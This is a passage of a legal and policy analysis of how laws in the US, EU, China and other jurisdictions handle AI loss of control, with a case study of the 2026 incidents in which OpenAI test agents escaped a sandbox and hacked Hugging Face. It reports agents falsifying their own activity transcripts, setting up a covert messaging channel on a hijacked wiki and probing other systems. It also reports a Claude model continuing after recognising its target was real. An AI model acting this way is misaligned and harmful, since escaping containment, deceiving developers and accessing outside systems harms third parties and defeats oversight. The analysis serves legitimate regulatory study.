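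| | Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois laws | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct counts? | Evading human control or oversight | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, escape of weights | Loss of control (undefined), removal of weights, deception | Any of seven kinds, from breaking rules to subverting shutdown |
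| Is an injury necessary? | No | No, but the risk of critical harm must rise | Yes, except for deception | No |
| Does deceiving the developer count? | Yes, as a means of evading control | Not named separately | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk and no test was designed to elicit it | Yes |
| Are internal use and testing covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests can precede release, but the ban covers only release |
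| When is a report due? | On a continuing basis | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No deadline for incidents |
| What is the penalty? | None in the order | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | Up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | At least $1 million a day |

### The critics' case

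Critics most often objected that legislators were regulating speculation. During the debate on SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected observable harms such as misinformation. The committee's July 2025 analysis reports a similar argument that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. In reply, it quotes an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, which warned that early measures might prove unnecessary but that waiting could "make mitigation impossible".

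That reply shows that both choices carry a risk, but not which risk is greater. A better answer is that SB 53 requires little except information, which a government should want when the evidence is thin. For the same reason, the condition of injury is hard to defend. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted regulation to follow the evidence. Legislators then allowed companies to leave most escapes that harm nobody unreported, though such escapes are some of the best evidence a state could collect.

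Critics also feared for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its original developer might have to switch it off. Wiener's amendment addressed that fear. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill instead counts publishing a model as deployment, so the government could test the model before anyone copied it. This would delay a release without giving the developer power over other people's copies. If nobody can recall a model once it is published, the best time to look for problems is also before release.

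The criticism of thresholds based on size is the strongest of the three. By the rule of thumb used for the European threshold, training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would fall just below the American threshold, no matter how well it could deceive its developers. Illinois's law expressly counts later training towards the total, so it would cover the model if the developer used another 10²⁵ operations to improve it. The sponsors can reply that a numerical threshold lets companies know in advance whether the law applies and spares small ones the cost of finding out.

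But numerical thresholds go out of date, and California made its own harder to change. The July version let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. Hawley and Blumenthal would also require Congress to approve any new definition. This protects developers from an overeager official, but it leaves the threshold unchanged when legislators are too busy to update it.

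### Twenty other jurisdictions

Outside the United States, few binding rules name loss of control as a risk. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in places that have no frontier AI developer but still matter as markets or regulators. They covered the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They excluded the United States, China and all defence rules.

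Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026, using AI models to help find and code relevant passages. They recorded provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each place. Any text that dealt with loss of control qualified for the study, even if it never defined general-purpose AI, so the study should have been unusually good at finding such texts.

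The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. On loss of control they found the following:

- Eleven provisions on risk assessment named it. Five applied before a model's release, and all five were in EU texts.
- Four of the 136 provisions on evaluation called for testing whether people can control a system. Three were in one document from New South Wales and the other was in India's AI guidelines.
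- A few jurisdictions had prohibitions on the subject, and nearly three quarters of these came from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in ethical guidance that does not bind anyone.

The study gives no overall total. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because the researchers could count one provision under several subjects.

The New South Wales assessment framework deserves more attention than it has had. The state's agencies must use it to assess whether people can shut a system down without resistance and whether the system shows deception or self-preservation. No current American state law so directly requires a developer to address either question. But an agency that buys a model cannot examine how the developer trained it, and the framework does not oblige the developer to help.

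Schwab and colleagues argue that most jurisdictions have built the capacity to study models without giving anyone the power to act on the findings. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one with enforcement powers. They go too far when they claim in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, since their paper counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. That law does not mention loss of control, however, so the exception matters little here.

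None of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The study also cites research by Gomez and colleagues, which found that SB 53 has the same gap and provides no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

### China's standards and policy texts

Chinese policy documents have described loss of control for years, often more bluntly than Western ones. Ethical norms issued under the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2021 called for people to be able to halt an AI system at any time and for AI to always remain under human control. In September 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) published an AI safety framework that described systems acquiring outside resources, replicating themselves and trying to seize control from humans. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

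These documents guide companies and the people who write technical standards, but carry no penalties of their own. Some companies may still follow them closely, because Chinese regulators have many informal ways to influence them. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly concern content, personal data and the services companies offer to the public. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could lose control of an unreleased model without breaking these rules.

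## The July 2026 escapes from testing, seen through each framing

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of an unreleased model, and lawyers soon found gaps in American and European law much like the one in China's rules. Nobody was injured or lost a job, and the event mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. That makes it a hard test for every framing of AI, but a fair one, because it closely resembles what people worried about loss of control had predicted.

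### What the companies reported

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment, with some of their usual refusals reduced. Agents left that environment, entered Hugging Face's production systems and took answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on four other services. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and on a more capable prototype "never intended for public release". OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

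Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that there were roughly 1,200 agents and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The State of California, which later sued, says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Accounts differ on who noticed it. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI now claims it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

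Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest incident in April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

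"Escape" is a poor description of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner meant that they did. The company says that none of the models deliberately tried to get out, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That account is reasonable for two of the models but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

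OpenAI had lost control under the European code's definition, because it could not reliably direct its agents when it did not know they were attacking another company. It had not lost control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it could still switch the models off. Anthropic's cases are borderline even under the European definition, because the models were mostly doing their assigned task, but in the wrong place.

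### Whom to sue

OpenAI is already a legal person, so it can be sued over the Hugging Face hack without creating a new kind of legal person. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

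LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". In 1988 McNally and Inayatullah predicted that a manufacturer would blame a robot for reprogramming itself, and California has now ruled out much the same defence.

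Even without that defence, LASST still has to prove its claim. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes it, and OpenAI will probably argue that it did not know. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's. Hugging Face has shown no public interest in suing, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

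Federal hacking law raises similar problems. According to a commentary summarised by the Institute for Law & AI, there is an arguable case for applying it, but courts will probably struggle with intent and corporate responsibility. The commentary recommends that Congress extend the law to companies that recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. Recklessness is a better test than intent for these events because it concerns how a company set up and monitored its experiment, rather than whether anyone wanted the break-in.

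California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on different grounds on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes, take away profits and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. Neither claim depends on a sale or on OpenAI having intended the attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

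*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as replying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply is risky as a defence, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

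Electronic personality would have made these cases harder for claimants. They would have had to choose which of some 700 agents to sue, and none of the agents had any money. OpenAI has already switched off the model behind many of them.

### Jobs, data, products and rights

No worker lost a job because of the incidents, which if anything created work for security staff. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had nothing to enter about them in the quarterly reports that Senators Hawley and Warner proposed, and a robot tax would have raised no money from them.

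Data protection law fits slightly better. The GDPR's rules on data breaches might apply, though Article 22 does not, since the agents made no decision about anyone. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mentions stolen credentials, which are personal data if they belong to an identifiable person. Anthropic's models reached production data, but Anthropic has not described its contents. California alleges in its complaint that, in other incidents, OpenAI's agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

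But the duty to report a breach falls mainly on the victim, the organisation that held the data, and the developer may not have to report it. The victim also can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July learned of their breaches only because Anthropic told them, possibly months later in at least one case.

Product law depends on what was on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The prototype was never a product, and the copies of Sol in the test lacked some of the safeguards of the version on sale. The European product liability rules would not have helped Hugging Face in any case, because they compensate people, not companies. Strict liability for extremely dangerous activities, as Porcaro proposes, would suit these facts better than any rule about defective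 products, because it would cover testing.

It is also hard to say whose fundamental rights were infringed. An employee whose records an agent had read might complain about privacy, as Ed Bridges did over facial recognition in Wales, but would have to blame a government for failing to regulate the company. Bastians and Herbosch find no sign of a sufficiently serious infringement in the public record of the Hugging Face attack.

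### The laws that name loss of control

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the three American state laws on frontier AI arguably did not require a report of the escapes. These laws ought to fit best, since they name loss of control. Only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Because there were no injuries and the damage was limited, the only kind of reportable incident that might fit was a model's deception of its developer.

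When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception is now stronger, because Bastians and Herbosch report that some agents falsified transcripts of their own activity. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not apply, since OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking.

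Arnold and Llerena think it would be hardest to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the harm was small and far from mass casualties. That seems too generous to developers. Hundreds of agents left a test, attacked an uninvolved company, and in some cases falsified their records, which should raise anyone's estimate of what a worse-intentioned or more capable system could do. Still, a company could argue in good faith that the risk had not materially increased, and the law leaves the first judgment to the company. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials need a report to find out whether the incident was serious enough to require one.

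Anthropic's cases are further outside these laws, because its models attacked other organisations, apparently without deceiving Anthropic. SB 53 may not cover OpenAI's prototype at all. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public information does not confirm whether its training passed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

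California's Executive Order N-9-26 has since called for a new definition of reportable incidents that would include loss of control like OpenAI's. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that developers report every autonomous cyberattack by a model and every case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. Engineers can observe these events, so a developer would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. The institute would also require developers to have reasonable means of detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

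Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack as an example. The Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, developers would have to report only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, that wording could exclude the incident the sponsors named. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which probably explains the wording.

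The answers for each framing differ somewhat between the two companies:

| Framing | Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | Is there a person to sue? | Yes, OpenAI | Yes, Anthropic and perhaps its testing partner |
| Worker | Was a job affected? | No | No |
| Data processing | Was personal data breached? | Possibly, through credentials | Possibly, through credentials and production data |
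| Product | Was it on the market? | Sol, from partway through; the prototype, never | Depends on the model and the date |
| Fundamental rights | Whose right was infringed? | Nobody identified | Nobody identified |
| American frontier laws | Does an injury threshold or testing exception exclude it? | Probably, though deception is arguable | Almost certainly |
| EU AI Act | Did the company have to report it? | Probably, though lawyers disagree | Unclear |

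### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Under Article 2, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. OpenAI's prototype may therefore not legally be a general-purpose AI model, even if its abilities are very general.

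Making a model available ends the exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may come under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could therefore have duties that a company avoids by not releasing a far more dangerous one.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts both companies' tests beyond the Act's reach. The wording supports their reading. The exemption also makes sense, because developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and nobody wants them to test less. A company facing heavy fines can also fairly expect the law to be clear.

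The first of three main arguments against this view is that Article 2's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never intended to try its models on Hugging Face. Read literally, the Act would exempt an accidental field trial but not a planned one. A court might well reject that result, but it would have to depart from the definition to do so.

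The second argument is that a company can place a model on the market by using it internally. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use such as this testing might count, and that it would assess each incident separately. It was probably thinking of recital 97, which says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties might apply to internal uses that do affect people's rights, so they would cover an agent that read employee records more easily than one that took test answers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, rightly said the Commission's answer was "not enough for legal certainty".

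Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute makes the third argument, which is about the Act's purpose. He told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This is hard to dispute as policy but weaker as an interpretation of the Act, because legislators wrote the exemption deliberately and did not add an exception for escapes. Lagodinsky himself said that if the exemption does cover such cases, "the AI Act would need to be updated".

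A narrower argument avoids most of these difficulties. The duty to assess systemic risks under Article 55 covers a model's development. OpenAI put Sol on the market on 9 July, so the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed what Sol might do during internal tests. The Commission could also examine how OpenAI contained and monitored the agents that ran on Sol, though this would not make the prototype subject to the Act.

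### Whether the break-in was a serious incident

Even if the Act applies, a company has to report only a "serious incident". Bastians and Herbosch argue that the attack on Hugging Face was one. They begin with a flaw they see in the definition, which legislators wrote for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and did not adapt when they added rules for models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property comes close to describing the attack, and the agents damaged nothing physical.

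Bastians and Herbosch then turn to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, as does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The guidelines' examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code's wording supports this inference better than the self-exfiltration example does, because signatories must report if their model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious breach. The number of agents and the falsified transcripts help show that this breach was serious.

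Finally, the reporting duty depends on which model was involved. The prototype caused most of the damage but could not have triggered the duty alone, because OpenAI never put it on the market. Sol could, at least once OpenAI had released it. Some legal scholars would say that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although regulators cannot enforce this until its release. Sol did not have to be the main cause, since an incident can result "indirectly" from a model. Once the incident fell within the Act because of Sol, OpenAI had to include the prototype in its report, because a report that left out the main cause would not contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires.

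This is a good argument for reporting, but it would be a weaker basis for a fine. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and OpenAI could reply that the Commission cannot add a fifth kind of harm to a definition that legislators limited to four. Bastians and Herbosch answer that EU courts interpret provisions according to their purpose, and that this duty exists to tell regulators about risks they could not otherwise see. The Court of Justice often reasons this way, so their argument would have a decent chance of succeeding.

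The argument also relies heavily on the coincidence that OpenAI did not test the prototype alone. If it had, the agents could have done the same damage and the company might have had no duty to tell anyone. This is why Bastians and Herbosch doubt that the Act will cover later incidents. Such cases are likely to become more common as companies use more of their best models only internally. It is already unclear whether the Act covers Anthropic's cases, since one of its three models was an internal research model and coverage of the runs with the other two would depend on when each went on sale.

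### RubyGems and the German wiki

Other incidents show how much depends on how a company interprets the duty. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers disclosed this in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

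A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company had filed one on Hugging Face. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI could argue that, on its version of events, there was no breach to report. But if the researchers are right, the AI Office would want to know about an attempt to steal credentials from the users of a public registry, even if it failed.

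In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as saying that it had. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this but would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. The second account is probably right, because it is more specific and names its source. The date still matters, because the agents took over the wiki in the spring and Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay".

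The wiki is arguably a better example of lost control than many cyberattacks, since the agents set up a communication channel that nobody had given them. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the wiki doesn't fit neatly into either of the Code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. The Code requires providers to assess loss of control every time, but it doesn't clearly require them to report it when it happens.

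California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Many of these episodes may have been trivial, but only two incidents are publicly known to have been formally reported to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to state in its guidelines that the reporting duty covers attacks by a model, loss of control, and near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. The Commission could do this quickly because it can change its guidelines without new legislation. They would also extend reporting to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but they are unsure whether the current Act allows this. That extension probably needs an amendment, since guidelines cannot remove an exemption.

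They also suggest that the AI Office treat a company as acting in good faith if it reports all its incidents. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, draws a different lesson from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. The two ideas would work well together, because leniency encourages a company to report what it has found and an investigator can look for what it missed.

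### Enforcement so far

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them (Foo, 2026). On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first regulatory step under the Act.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the panel that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which few earlier AI laws gave any official a reason to ask.

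Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic specifically. Constantin reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. California had a similar experience when Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the state's complaint, it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

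Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Proceedings on this basis would be safer for the Commission than a case about late reporting, because they would not depend on whether a break-in counts as harm to property. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

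The companies would still have strong defences. They could rely on the research exemption and argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its powers began. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. He understates its powers, since the Commission can restrict or recall a model. But a recall would achieve nothing against a prototype that was never on sale and its developer has already switched off.

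As of 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fines over the incidents. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.
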